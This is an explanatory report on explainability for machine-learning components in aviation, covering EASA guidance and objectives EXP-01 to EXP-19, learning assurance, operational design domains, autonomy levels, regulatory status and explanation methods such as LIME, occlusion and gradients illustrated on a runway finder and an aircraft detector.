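# Explainability in safety-critical AI and its links to learning assurance, operational monitoring, human factors and data recording

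## Why learned systems need explanation, and for whom

Explainability is the capability of a system to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how it produces its results. An explanation is one instance of that information. Interest in explainability has grown with machine learning, where a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Explainability matters most where a wrong result can hurt someone, such as in aircraft, control towers and hospitals or on roads. Engineers in those fields have long-standing methods for showing that software is safe, but these mostly assume that somebody can say what each part of the software is for, which nobody can fully do for a trained model.

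Aviation has the most detailed written guidance on the problem. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its non-binding concept paper on machine learning. It describes what the agency expects to ask of companies and supplies definitions that other authors have since built on. A proposed third issue, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, extends the guidance to more autonomous systems. Binding rules are further off. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, noted in February that aviation had no certification process for systems of this kind.

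### How conventional software earns approval

A typical function, invented here as an example, sounds a horn when an aircraft descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. Engineers write this down as a requirement and split it into smaller ones (read the altitude, read the position of the wheels, compare, sound the horn). A programmer writes code for each and links the code to its requirement. Testers work from the requirement, trying 499 feet and 501 feet, with the wheels up and with the wheels down. Then they look for lines of code that no test has run, because such a line points to a missing test or requirement, or to code that nobody asked for.

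Development assurance is the set of planned actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. Engineers draw the process as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and the matching tests up the right. Werner and colleagues list the aviation standards behind it: ARP4754A for the system, DO-178 for software and DO-254 for hardware.

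The chain of links also serves as an explanation. If someone asks why the horn sounded, an engineer can point to the line of code and to the sentence that required it.

For a camera function that finds the runway, the top requirement is still easy to write: report the corners of the runway to within a given number of pixels. But unlike with the horn, nobody knows how to break that requirement down into instructions about pixel values. Developers instead collect pictures, mark the runway in each, and let a training algorithm adjust a large set of numbers until the outputs match the marks. The code that uses these numbers is short and generic. It multiplies, adds and compares, and would be much the same if the network looked for tumours. A single picture runs nearly all of it, so the search for untested lines finds none, but this shows nothing about how well the function finds runways. That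 depends on the numbers, and none of them traces to a requirement. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, also concludes that the behaviour of a machine-learning model cannot be separated from the data and the learning process behind it.

More testing narrows the gap but doesn't close it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that no finite test set can certify correctness across a large input space. Mathematical proof can do better in some cases. A solver called Reluplex proved ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. But those networks take only a few numbers as input, such as distance and speed, and an engineer can state a safety property as inequalities over them. For a network that takes images, no one knows how to write a property such as "this picture contains a runway" as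 inequalities over pixels.

### Layers, activations and features

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of many small units. A typical unit computes

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are its inputs and training sets the weights w and the offset b. The result a is the unit's activation. Networks for images are mostly convolutional: a small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the picture and yields one activation at each position, which gives a map of where its pattern occurs. The next layer runs its own filters over those maps.

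A single layer of a neural network can have hundreds of thousands of weights and produce hundreds of thousands of activations. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a joint project of EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, uses AlexNet, an image network from 2012, as an example. Its first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, about 35,000 weights, and one can at least print those filters as small coloured squares. A later layer has 384 filters, each 3 by 3 and 256 deep, which makes about 885,000 weights with no obvious way to look at them. In an aircraft detector that the project examined, one middle layer turns a single picture into 32 maps of 128 by 128, more than half a million activations.

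The patterns that units respond to are called features. Early layers tend to detect low-level features, such as edges, corners, colours and textures. Later layers combine these into high-level features, which match things people name in the task, such as a runway threshold or a helicopter's rotor. The distinction matters for safety because requirements refer to runways and rotors. If a requirement can be linked to anything inside a network, it is probably to the high-level features.

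Writers don't all use the term "high-level features" in the same way. Cima and colleagues apply it to the corners and colours of a network's first layers, which are usually called low-level features. Readers moving between documents have to check which layers a writer means.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA responds to the broken chain by moving much of the burden of evidence from the code to the data and the training. It calls this learning assurance, which it defines as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process, so that the learned component meets its requirements, generalises and is robust. This closely follows the definition of development assurance, but adds the learning process as a possible source of errors, along with generalisation and robustness.

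The steps form a W, two V's side by side, which EASA and Daedalean developed in an earlier project that ended in March 2020. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes the same shape in ED-324/ARP6983, the industry standard now in preparation, where the first V covers design and validation and the second covers implementation and verification on the target hardware. The steps below follow the account by Cima and colleagues, with the runway finder as the example.

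Requirements come first, and are developed in the traditional way, from the aircraft down to the component. They include data requirements, which specify the origin of each image, how accurate the labels must be, and how completely the dataset must cover the intended conditions. Data management then produces the images, labels them, and divides them into training, validation and test sets. Next, in learning process management, the team decides how it will measure success, which network designs it will try, how it will choose among them, and what hardware and software it will use. Training starts only after these decisions. It repeatedly adjusts the weights, and the team compares candidate models on the validation set until it has selected one.

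The team then evaluates that model on the test set, in the step called verification of learning. The team chooses the model before this step because, if it tried fifty models on the test set and kept the best, the winning score would be partly luck and the statistical guarantee behind it would no longer hold. A team can evaluate several models on the test set, but only under careful control. The team reports any failures to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system.

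The second V begins with implementation, which moves the model to the aircraft's computer. Engineers often change the model in this step by storing weights with fewer digits or removing some of them, so the installed network differs slightly from the one that passed verification earlier. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) covers this step and how a developer can show that the installed version keeps the properties of the trained one. Engineers then verify the deployed model's running time and memory use as well as its accuracy. Next, an independent check of data and learning determines whether the team used the data correctly throughout and whether the data matched the requirements. The W ends with ordinary system-level verification.

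Let f be the trained model and E(f, D) its average error on a data set D. A generalisation guarantee limits how much worse the model can do on unseen data than on D. Cima and colleagues explain that such limits usually depend on E(f, D), the data and the class of models under consideration, not on how the training went. So if T stands for all the changes made during implementation, the team can measure E(T(f), D) on the aircraft's computer and derive a guarantee for the model that will fly, without proving that every change was harmless. However, flight hardware processes large data sets slowly, and someone has to derive a limit that is valid for the changed class of models.

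So far, EASA's guidance and the draft ED-324 cover only functions whose failures aviation classes as Minor or Major, according to *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*. They do not cover the two most severe classes, Hazardous and Catastrophic.

### The conditions a model is built for

A generalisation guarantee holds only for inputs like those in the data, so the report of a guarantee must define which inputs it covers. The operational design domain (ODD) does so by specifying the operating conditions under which the learned component must perform as required, with a range and a distribution for each. These conditions include visibility and the angle of the sun, as well as brightness, contrast and the blur that vibration causes in a camera. Carmakers use the same term for the operating conditions of the whole vehicle. Werner and colleagues point out that EASA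 calls those the operational domain and uses "ODD" only for the more detailed description of the learned component.

Generalisation, in EASA's definition, is the ability of a learning algorithm to produce models that perform well on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data. Robustness is wider: the system keeps its level of performance under all foreseeable conditions, including rare combinations and deliberate attacks. One ingredient has a precise form. A model is stable if a small change in the input makes only a small change in the output:

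‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from outside the distribution the model was developed for. EASA uses a separate term, outlier, for an input outside the ODD's ranges. Suppose the ODD allows visibility down to one kilometre, and one training picture in twenty shows haze. An approach at 800 metres is an outlier. A winter at a foggy airport, with haze on half the approaches, can stay within every range and still be out of distribution. EASA calls data a novelty when it lies within all the declared ranges only because the developers left out a parameter that matters. For example, if they did not list ground colour, a runway under fresh snow is a novelty, and a range check will not detect it.

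*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the proposed third issue, reports that EASA now describes the two domains as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who cannot trace an output to a rule can at least show that it was produced within the declared conditions. This is a rather thin substitute, because it does not explain why the model gave the answer it did.

### What assurance leaves unexplained

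Cima and colleagues argue that the W-shaped process itself explains the model, since a person can follow the data, the steps and the statistical argument. They rate this explanation above what is available for complex human decisions. Nobody can read a specification of a pilot's brain, so aviation relies on training, checklists and the pilot's ability to give reasons. Cima and colleagues grant that people are better than learned models at reasoning through situations outside their training.

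This is partly right, but the process explains only why one should expect few errors on average within the declared conditions. It doesn't explain which features of an image the network relies on. A runway finder, for example, might have learned to find the access road alongside the runway instead. If the training and test pictures all come from airports with such a road, it could pass every step above and fail at the first airport without one. EASA acknowledges that the W-shaped process may not give enough insight into the inner design of complex models such as neural networks. *Explainable AI* (2026) compares explaining a model to inspecting a structure, because an explanation shows why the model behaves as it does and not just how well it did on past tests. It also raises the objection that nobody would need to understand a perfect model, since it would never fail. That is true, but showing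 that a model is perfect would require the complete test that no one can run.

Explainability in turn depends on learning assurance, which EASA treats as a prerequisite. EASA considers explainability impractical without it, because a clear explanation of how a badly trained network reached its answer does not make the answer any safer to use.

### Four audiences

EASA names four groups who need explanations. They differ as much in the time they have to absorb an explanation as in what they want to know.

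| Group | What they ask | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Developers: engineers, data scientists | Where does the model do badly, and does the fault lie in the data or the model? | All of development, with repeated attempts |
| Approvers: certification authorities | What ties the inputs to the outputs? Could the model do something nobody intended? | The length of a certification project |
| End users: pilots, air traffic controllers, clinicians | Is this output right for the situation, and what will the system do next? | Sometimes seconds; more in quiet periods and in training |
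| Investigators and maintainers | What did the system receive and put out, and where did it depart from expected behaviour? | Ample, but only the recorded data to work from |

Three of the groups want much the same detailed view of the inner workings, and EASA combines their needs under development and post-operation explainability. End users instead need operational explainability, which means explanation while the system is in use, and for them more detail is not always better. A long explanation takes attention that a pilot may not have in an emergency, while a very short one may not help the pilot understand. EASA's definition has changed to reflect this. The 2021 draft that Cima and colleagues quote required only "understandable and relevant" information. By 2024 the information also had to be reliable and to come with appropriate detail and timing.

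The groups are roles, and one person can hold two of them. A maintenance engineer who uses a network to look for cracks in X-ray images is its end user. The same engineer is an investigator when going through the logs of a cockpit system after a fault.

### Explaining a model and explaining one output

An explanation of a learned system can cover the whole model, including what it has learned and how it behaves across its inputs, or a single output, such as why the network reported a helicopter in a particular picture. For a very simple model, the first kind of explanation also provides the second. A decision tree with a few branches needs no separate explanation, because anyone can trace a case through it by hand. Strictly speaking, the same is true of a large network, since its weights and operations determine every output, but Cima and colleagues remark that going through millions of computations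 may not help anyone understand the output.

So explanations of a large network give up either coverage or simplicity. An explanation of one output can be simple because it covers so little. For example, a saliency map marks the parts of one picture that influenced the output, but it may reveal nothing about the next picture. An explanation of the whole model covers more but takes more time and expertise to use, which is why Cima and colleagues expect every group to use explanations of outputs, and every group except the operators to use explanations of the model. The two also support different arguments, because an approver who has seen sensible explanations of ten outputs has learned only about those ten.

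In practice, explanation is linked to four other safety activities, and each link rests on a claim that could prove false. In learning assurance, looking inside a model should expose errors that test scores miss. In monitoring, checks on inputs, internal states and outputs should be able to warn when the model has left the conditions it was built for. In human factors, an explanation should help a pilot, controller or clinician judge when to rely on an output and when to overrule it. Data recording matters because an investigator can explain afterwards only what the system recorded.

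## European aviation guidance: how the explainability objectives fit together

EASA has tried to write these links down as objectives that a company applying for approval can meet one at a time. Most of the detail is in Issue 2 of its concept paper, from March 2024. A regulatory proposal from November 2025 starts to turn that guidance into rules.

### What is binding and what is only proposed

The series began in December 2021 with guidance for systems that assist a person. Issue 2 added systems that share the work with a person. It covers only machine learning, and EASA presents it as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance. Following it does not guarantee approval.

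Pressure to turn the guidance into rules came from the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets requirements for high-risk AI across industries. Its Article 108 amends aviation's Basic Regulation, the law under which EASA works, so that these requirements reach aircraft and air traffic control through aviation's own rules. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking task, divides the work into four parts: a general framework, guidance to accompany it, rule changes for the domains named in Article 108, and rule changes for other domains such as airports. It lists seventeen sets of rules for amendment, from airworthiness to the licensing of air traffic controllers. Because the task builds on Issue 2, the 2024 objectives carry more weight than their non-binding status suggests.

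EASA publishes formal drafts of rule changes as Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs). Its first on AI, NPA 2025-07, came out on 10 November 2025 and contains what EASA calls detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. These are deliberately general and do not change the rules of each aviation domain. A second proposal will connect the specifications to those rules, and Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gives 2026 as its date. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal in September.

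The Digital Omnibus on AI has since amended the AI Act. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a negotiating text from March, proposed amending both the Act and aviation's Basic Regulation. The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) reported that the final law postpones the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

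| Text | Latest known status | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with the high-risk duties postponed | Binding law, which reaches aviation through aviation's own rules |
| Concept paper, Issue 2 | Published in March 2024 | Guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 | Consultation over; EASA's responses outstanding in September 2026 | Proposal |
| Second NPA | Planned for 2026; still to come in September | None |
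| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Consultation ended on 12 August 2026 | Draft guidance |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 | Industry standard in preparation |

EASA can make its non-binding guidance binding on a particular company through a special condition, which is a requirement for a single product with a novel feature that the existing rules don't cover. EASA reports that it already applies its first two AI concept papers to certification projects in this way. Outside EASA, the UK Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) includes Issue 2 in a short list of guidance for applicants to consider.

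### Explainability in two chapters

Issue 2 has four building blocks. Trustworthiness analysis describes the system and assesses its safety, security and ethical effects. AI assurance covers how the company develops the learned component. Human factors covers the people who work with the system, and safety risk mitigation deals with the remaining risk.

The guidance splits explainability between two chapters because the audiences differ. Development and post-operation explainability follows learning assurance in the AI assurance chapter, and operational explainability comes near the start of the human factors chapter.

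The two kinds of explanation also need different tests. Testing an explanation for engineers requires comparing it with what the network computes. An explanation for pilots has to be observed in use by pilots, because even an accurate one can arrive too late or direct their attention to the wrong place. A single objective for both would probably have produced explanations that suited neither group.

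But the split has a drawback, because the same fact can now reach people by two routes that different teams design. Suppose engineers set the threshold at which the runway finder counts an image as too hazy, and cockpit designers then word the warning. If the designers don't know that snow doesn't trigger the warning, they may design a display on which the absence of a warning looks like an all-clear.

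Placing development explainability right after learning assurance also fits EASA's view that explainability needs learning assurance, but that the W-shaped process alone may not make a model transparent enough. Learning assurance supplies a fixed model, labelled images and a declared ODD, without which there is little to explain and nothing to compare the explanation with. An explanation can then expose a fault that the process missed. For example, if saliency maps show that the runway finder is responding to the access road, the team adds images of airports without such a road to the data requirements, then retrains and verifies the model again.

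EASA does not expect this loop to make networks fully intelligible. Among the challenges that Issue 2 addresses, EASA separately lists "coping with limits to human comprehension" of how machine-learning applications behave and ensuring the absence of unintended behaviour. A company therefore has to argue that its network does nothing unintended even though nobody fully understands it, and explanations are only part of that argument.

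### From EXP-01 to EXP-19

Issue 2 has nineteen explainability objectives. Under EXP-01 to EXP-03, the applicant works out who other than the end user needs explanations, what each of them needs, and which methods will provide the explanations.

For the runway finder, the data scientists need to know whether the network relies on the runway or on something beside it. Saliency maps from many test approaches could help to show this, as could a cruder experiment in which the team edits the access road out of the pictures and runs the network again. The certification authority needs the results as evidence, along with a record of the model version and pictures that produced them. An accident investigator needs to rerun the installed network on the images it received on the day of the accident, which is possible only if the aircraft stored them. This need, which the applicant identifies early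 in development, therefore becomes a specification for the recorder.

Choosing a method is much easier than showing that its output reflects what the network computes. A principle that EASA set out for AI-based tools in September 2026 would help with the harder task. If somebody fully and independently verifies a tool's outputs, the tool may not need qualification, which is formal evidence that it works. If a safety-related activity relies on the outputs without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. By that reasoning, engineers who used a language model to label the features inside the runway finder would have to qualify the language model before relying on its labels unchecked.

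The other objectives cover what happens once the system is in use. The table shows the four groups and how the results of each help the others.

| Objectives | Chapter in Issue 2 | Subject | What uses the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 to EXP-03 | AI assurance | Who needs explanations apart from the end user, what they need, and by which methods | The evidence for approval; the choice of what to monitor and record |
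| EXP-04 to EXP-07 | AI assurance | Confidence in outputs, and monitoring in operation | The records of EXP-08 and EXP-09; the warnings and explanations of EXP-10 to EXP-19 |
| EXP-08 and EXP-09 | AI assurance | Recording | Investigations, maintenance and the next version of the model |
| EXP-10 to EXP-19 | Human factors | Explanations for the end user | The user's decision to accept or overrule an output |

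Suppose the runway finder's ODD requires at least one kilometre of visibility, and visibility on an approach falls to 800 metres. A monitor detects that the input is out of range. The display shows a warning that the guidance is unreliable in this visibility, and the pilot breaks off the landing. The recorder stores the images, the monitor's flag and the time of the warning. An investigator can later work out whether the warning came early enough, and the developers can use the images to decide whether the model could work in a wider ODD.

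If the company leaves out the monitor, the pilot gets no warning and the recorder has no flag to store. If the monitor works but its flag goes only to the recorder, the investigator will find a warning that the pilot should have received. Meeting most of the objectives may achieve little, because the value of one often depends on another.

### What the newer texts change

The 2025 proposal keeps explainability and, judging by EASA's public account, gives it a practical purpose. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that operational explainability and human-centred design should ensure that operators understand the system's limitations and can safely intervene. Companies would also have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep traceable records for investigations. EASA's September overview describes transparency and explainability as the information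 people need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. The 2024 definition concerned how a system produces its results, whereas the newer descriptions put more weight on knowing when to distrust it. They are public summaries, however, and not legal definitions. Their emphasis is probably right for a pilot, but it would not be enough for an engineer who has to find the access-road fault.

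The proposal also rules out learning in service, at least for now. Developers must train each new version on the ground and introduce it through a controlled, documented change. This makes explanation much easier, because investigators can examine the same network that flew. If the network kept adjusting its weights in flight, a saliency map made a month earlier might no longer describe it.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter approach. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It sees no reason to accept less understanding of a system just because it is labelled "AI". Read literally, this position would exclude most deep networks, since engineers can track every multiplication in them without understanding what the network as a whole does.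 EASA in effect accepts this limited understanding and compensates with evidence about the data, limits on use and monitoring.

The association has a stronger point about behaviour at the edge of the ODD. It warns that a system there may stop answering or may invent an answer without telling the user. Only a working monitor and a clear warning will help a pilot at that moment, not a careful account of the training process. The association also opposes giving AI systems any operational authority at their current level of maturity. Better explanations would not settle that disagreement, because it is about who should be in charge.

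*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the opening chapters of proposed Issue 03 keep the division between explanations for users and explanations for developers. The proposal applies this division to more kinds of AI, mainly symbolic AI and reinforcement learning. In symbolic AI, a reasoning engine draws conclusions from a store of explicit knowledge, so an explanation can list the facts and rules behind a conclusion. This is much closer to the traditional practice of tracing code to requirements, and EASA had already noted in Issue 2 that aviation's safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based methods. However, nobody writes out each conclusion in advance, and a long chain of correct steps can be as hard to follow in a cockpit as a neural network. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good results, so engineers also have to ask what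 behaviour the reward encouraged.

The draft also allows off-the-shelf models, including large language models, but it strictly limits how critical their function may be and requires careful evaluation of their performance. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that explanation needs learning assurance, because a company that buys a finished model may know little about its training data and can't repeat the training. The company can test and monitor the model, but if an explanation reveals a fault, it may be unable to go back to the data to correct that fault.

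Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* also shows a smaller change, which moves some ethics objectives. Those on interaction with AI go to the explainability objectives, and those on overreliance go to human factors. This seems sensible, because a pilot's overreliance on a system is as much a practical problem as an ethical one, and designers can test for it.

### How the duties grow with the AI level

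EASA scales its objectives by how much authority the AI has and how much harm a failure could do. The AI's authority determines its level. Issue 2 had three levels, and Proposed Issue 03 adds a Level 0 beneath them. The descriptions below follow *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, and the examples are invented.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI analyses information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorting landing videos for later study |
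| 1A | The AI sharpens what a person perceives | Outlining the runway on the pilot's display |
| 1B | The AI helps a person choose | Advising the pilot to break off a landing |
| 2A | The AI acts towards the user's goal, and the user can override it | Keeping the aircraft lined up on the approach that the pilot chose |
| 2B | The AI and the user share a goal and a picture of the situation | Working out a change of runway with the pilot as the weather worsens |
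| 3A | The AI decides, and a person at a distance can step in when alerted | Landing a cargo drone with a supervisor on the ground |
| 3B | The AI decides, and no person takes part | Landing the same drone with no supervisor |

Some duties apply only above the lowest level of this scale. On Waller's slides, for example, some ethics objectives apply from Level 1 upwards and others only from Level 2.

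At Level 1A, a pilot can often check an output by looking out of the window, so an explanation may add little. Advice to break off a landing is harder to check, because the pilot needs to know whether a blocked runway or a dirty camera lens prompted it. At Level 2, the system itself acts, so the pilot also needs to know what it will do next, early enough to override it.

Level 3 is more difficult because the person who might use an explanation is far away or absent. A drone fleet supervisor who steps in only after an alert hasn't been watching the flight, so the alert has to convey the situation, the fault and the time left all at once. EASA tells authorities that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests they ask whether the expected human role is realistic, including in abnormal operations. It may not be realistic for a supervisor with several drones and a few seconds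 to act.

Proposed Issue 03 offers a second arrangement, delegated oversight, in which an independent system monitors the AI instead of a human. The oversight system needs signals it can check, such as a confidence measure or a flag for an input outside the ODD, rather than explanations in words. Monitoring and recording would therefore take over much of what operational explainability does at the lower levels. People would still need to know why the oversight system intervened or failed to. If that system is also a neural network, its developers face the same questions about it.

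Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and expects approvals at Level 3B in 2050. Dates this far ahead are little more than guesses because AI is changing so fast.

### How the duties grow with criticality

Aviation also grades a function by the worst effect its failure could have. The grade leads to a development assurance level (DAL), which runs from A, for Catastrophic failures, down to E, for failures with no effect on safety. Air traffic management has a parallel scale, the software assurance level (SWAL). Under Proposed Issue 03, every applicant carries out the trustworthiness analysis in full, whatever the grade. The depth of the other three building blocks, including both halves of explainability, varies with the grade and the AI level.

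EASA told Halldale that the 2025 proposal will initially limit how critical an AI system may be, and the existing guidance already excludes Hazardous and Catastrophic failures, which correspond to DAL B and A. A network that alone guided an airliner to the ground in fog would almost certainly be above that limit. Companies therefore can't yet use the explainability objectives for the functions that people would most want explained. However, the limit lets engineers and authorities find out which explanations are useful while mistakes do less harm.

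A company whose function is rated too high can redesign the system around the network. The Military Aviation Authority recommends this, for example by adding safety monitors that are built with traditional methods and limit what the whole system can do. For the runway finder, a monitor might compare the network's position with satellite navigation and cut off the guidance when the two don't match. Engineers can explain the monitor line by line. They still need to explain the network, but less depends on that explanation. The authority considers it impossible at present to prescribe a solution to AI's assurance problems without such protection in the system's architecture, and it wants safety cases to include the uncertainty in any attempt to quantify the risks.

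Proposed Issue 03 would also allow lighter duties in some cases. Certification has traditionally focused on the effects of a system's failures and given no credit for accidents it prevents. Under the proposed "net safety benefit" principle, an AI that demonstrably makes operations safer could drop one assurance level, say from C to D. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take the level below a fixed minimum, and an EASA board would judge each case. There is a good argument for this, since a demanding process that keeps a useful warning system out of cockpits can also lead to deaths. But a safety benefit is an average over past flights. A runway finder that follows access roads could build up an excellent record at airports that have them, and so receive less scrutiny for the fault that an explanation might have revealed.

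### The industry standard covers one half

The European body EUROCAE and the US-based SAE International are writing a joint standard that starts from the same problem as EASA. Their draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft as well as air traffic systems, but only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use.

The standard has the same maximum assurance level as EASA's guidance, and this limit applies from the start. Engineers first analyse what would happen if the function failed. If the analysis shows that the function requires a level above DAL C, or above the matching level for ground systems, they cannot use the standard.

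The draft's approach to safety relies heavily on performance. Its developers equate safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting a defined amount of error. They regard an installed model as simply software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This gives companies a definite target, and the draft also includes steps to limit development errors and unintended behaviour. But a runway-detection model that relies on access roads might still meet the thresholds, and EASA's development explainability objectives could add a check for this.

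The bigger gap is on the user's side, because the draft leaves out human factors. A company could follow it completely and still do nothing about EXP-10 to EXP-19. A subgroup is working on human factors separately and planned to involve EASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration and Brazil's regulator. EUROCAE's WG-114 lists its report as an assessment of concerns, which sounds like a step before a standard.

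The schedule has also slipped. In August 2025, the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 and still had about 1,800 comments from a first ballot to work through. EUROCAE's target is now 31 December 2026 for both the standard and the human factors report, and June 2027 for a study of what reinforcement learning would require.

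## An aircraft detector: using explanations to check what was learned

EASA asks companies to choose explanation methods, but its objectives don't establish which methods work. Cima and colleagues reviewed the main candidates for a real product, a Daedalean camera system that detects other aircraft in flight. They did the work from July 2020 to May 2021, and an updated public version of their report, with an added appendix, is dated January 2024. The report surveys the methods and illustrates them with the detector, but it doesn't measure how many faults each method finds. Other researchers have measured this, mostly on X-rays and pictures of animals, and their results should make an approver cautious.

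### From a camera picture to a track

The usual collision-avoidance equipment relies on matching equipment in the other aircraft, but the camera system can also find a drone or light aeroplane that carries none. The proposed operating conditions are daylight and good visibility, at least 300 feet above the ground.

A 12-megapixel camera on the nose takes the pictures. Conventional software cuts each one into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, which a convolutional network processes. For every object, the network outputs a box and a confidence for each category (such as fixed-wing aircraft, rotorcraft or drone) and for "no object". If the confidences are 0.45 for fixed-wing, 0.45 for rotorcraft and 0.1 for no object, something is probably there, but its type is unclear. A second conventional program, the tracker, links detections from successive pictures into tracks. It drops detections that aren't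 confirmed in later pictures and fills short gaps.

Engineers can explain the tiling and the tracker line by line. Only the network needs the methods below.

### How a shortcut gets through testing

A shortcut is a pattern that goes with the right answer in the data but has nothing to do with the task, like the access road beside the runway. The standard example, which Cima and colleagues call folklore, is a tank detector that relied only on the time of day. Some invented numbers show how such a model could pass its tests. Suppose a team has 1,000 pictures:

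| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | 480 | 20 |
| No tank | 20 | 480 |

A model that answers "tank" whenever the picture is bright misses every tank at night, but it still gets 480 day pictures and 480 night pictures right, a score of 96%. On a balanced set, with 250 pictures for each combination of day or night and tank or no tank, it gets 500 right, or 50%, which is no better than chance.

Holding back some of the pictures for testing doesn't help, because a random fifth of them will have roughly the same proportions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) gives this as the reason accuracy stays high through model selection and evaluation. The test can even favour the wrong model. A model that really recognises tanks, and is right 94% of the time in all four cells, would score two points lower than the brightness model.

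Checking one condition at a time doesn't help either, because half the pictures show a tank and half were taken in daytime, and only the combinations are uneven. Cima and colleagues would require an even spread over all combinations of time of day and presence of a tank, which would expose the problem without anyone looking inside the network. But this works only if somebody has thought to list time of day, and explanation methods could help find the conditions that nobody listed.

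Cima and colleagues would use the methods in the independent check of data and learning near the end of the W-shaped process, or earlier. Engineers start by assuming that the model uses the data in some unintended way, and they collect evidence until they can reject that assumption.

### Explaining the whole model

The simplest method is to display the filters as images. The first layer of the aircraft detector has 32 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, and Cima and colleagues show them beside the network's random filters from before training. If the trained filters still look like noise, the network may need more training. Filters with clear patterns prove very little, though, and don't show how the network combines them to find a helicopter.

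A second method generates a picture that drives some number in the network as high as possible. Let g(x) be that number for a picture x, such as the confidence that a certain box contains a helicopter. The method looks for

x₀ = argmaxₓ ( g(x) − R(x) )

where R is a penalty that favours natural-looking pictures over meaningless patterns that happen to give a high g. R can be as simple as the overall size of the pixel values. The search starts from random noise. At each step, the computer works out how g − R would change with each pixel and shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. Training adjusts the weights in much the same way, but here the weights stay fixed and the picture changes.

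If a manufacturer's logo kept appearing in the generated helicopters, engineers would suspect that the network relied on the logo. For the brightness model, the generated "tank" would be an evenly bright picture with no tank in it, which would immediately reveal the shortcut. Real networks produce less clear results. When Cima and colleagues generated a picture for the class "background", it still contained a small object resembling a helicopter, because boxes other than the chosen one had influenced the search. The search has many possible solutions, and changing its settings can produce quite different pictures. Researchers also tend to publish the pictures that are easiest to interpret.

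The third method runs existing pictures through the network and keeps those with the highest g. These are at least real pictures, but they can hide a shortcut. The nine pictures with the highest "tank" score from the brightness model would all be bright, and 96% of the day pictures contain a tank. If tanks are equally common among the brightest pictures, the chance that all nine show a tank is 0.96⁹, or about 69%, so the engineers would probably see nine tanks and be satisfied with the model.

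### Explaining one detection

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, imitates a complex model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation as the simple model h that minimises

L(f, h, πₓ) + Ω(h)

Here f is the complex model, and πₓ gives more weight to inputs close to x. L measures how badly h approximates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated h is. For L they use a weighted sum of squared errors, Σ πₓ(z)(f(z) − h(z′))², where z is an altered copy of the picture and z′ lists which parts of it remain.

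For a picture, LIME works as follows:

1. Divide the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the network on every copy and note the score.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from the patches that remain, using no more than, say, ten patches and giving most weight to copies close to the original.

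The coefficients show which patches raised the score. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on text classifiers simple enough for them to know which words mattered, and it recovered more than 90% of those words. Explaining one prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes on their equipment, which is acceptable in development but too slow to be useful to a pilot.

Engineers can make a saliency map by occlusion without a second model. They slide a rectangle of the average colour across the picture and record how far the network's confidence falls at each position. In a helicopter picture that Cima and colleagues use, confidence drops from 1.00 to 0.91 with the rectangle at one position, but only to 0.99 at another.

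The gradient method replaces all those runs with one calculation. Close to a picture x₀, a straight-line approximation describes the network:

g(x) ≈ w·x + b, with w = ∂g/∂x at x₀

The size of each entry in w shows how strongly a tiny change in that pixel would affect the score. This can mislead when the score is already at its maximum of 1.00, because a tiny change to the rotor may then have no effect, even though removing the rotor would make the detector miss the aircraft. A variant called integrated gradients addresses this by adding up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one.

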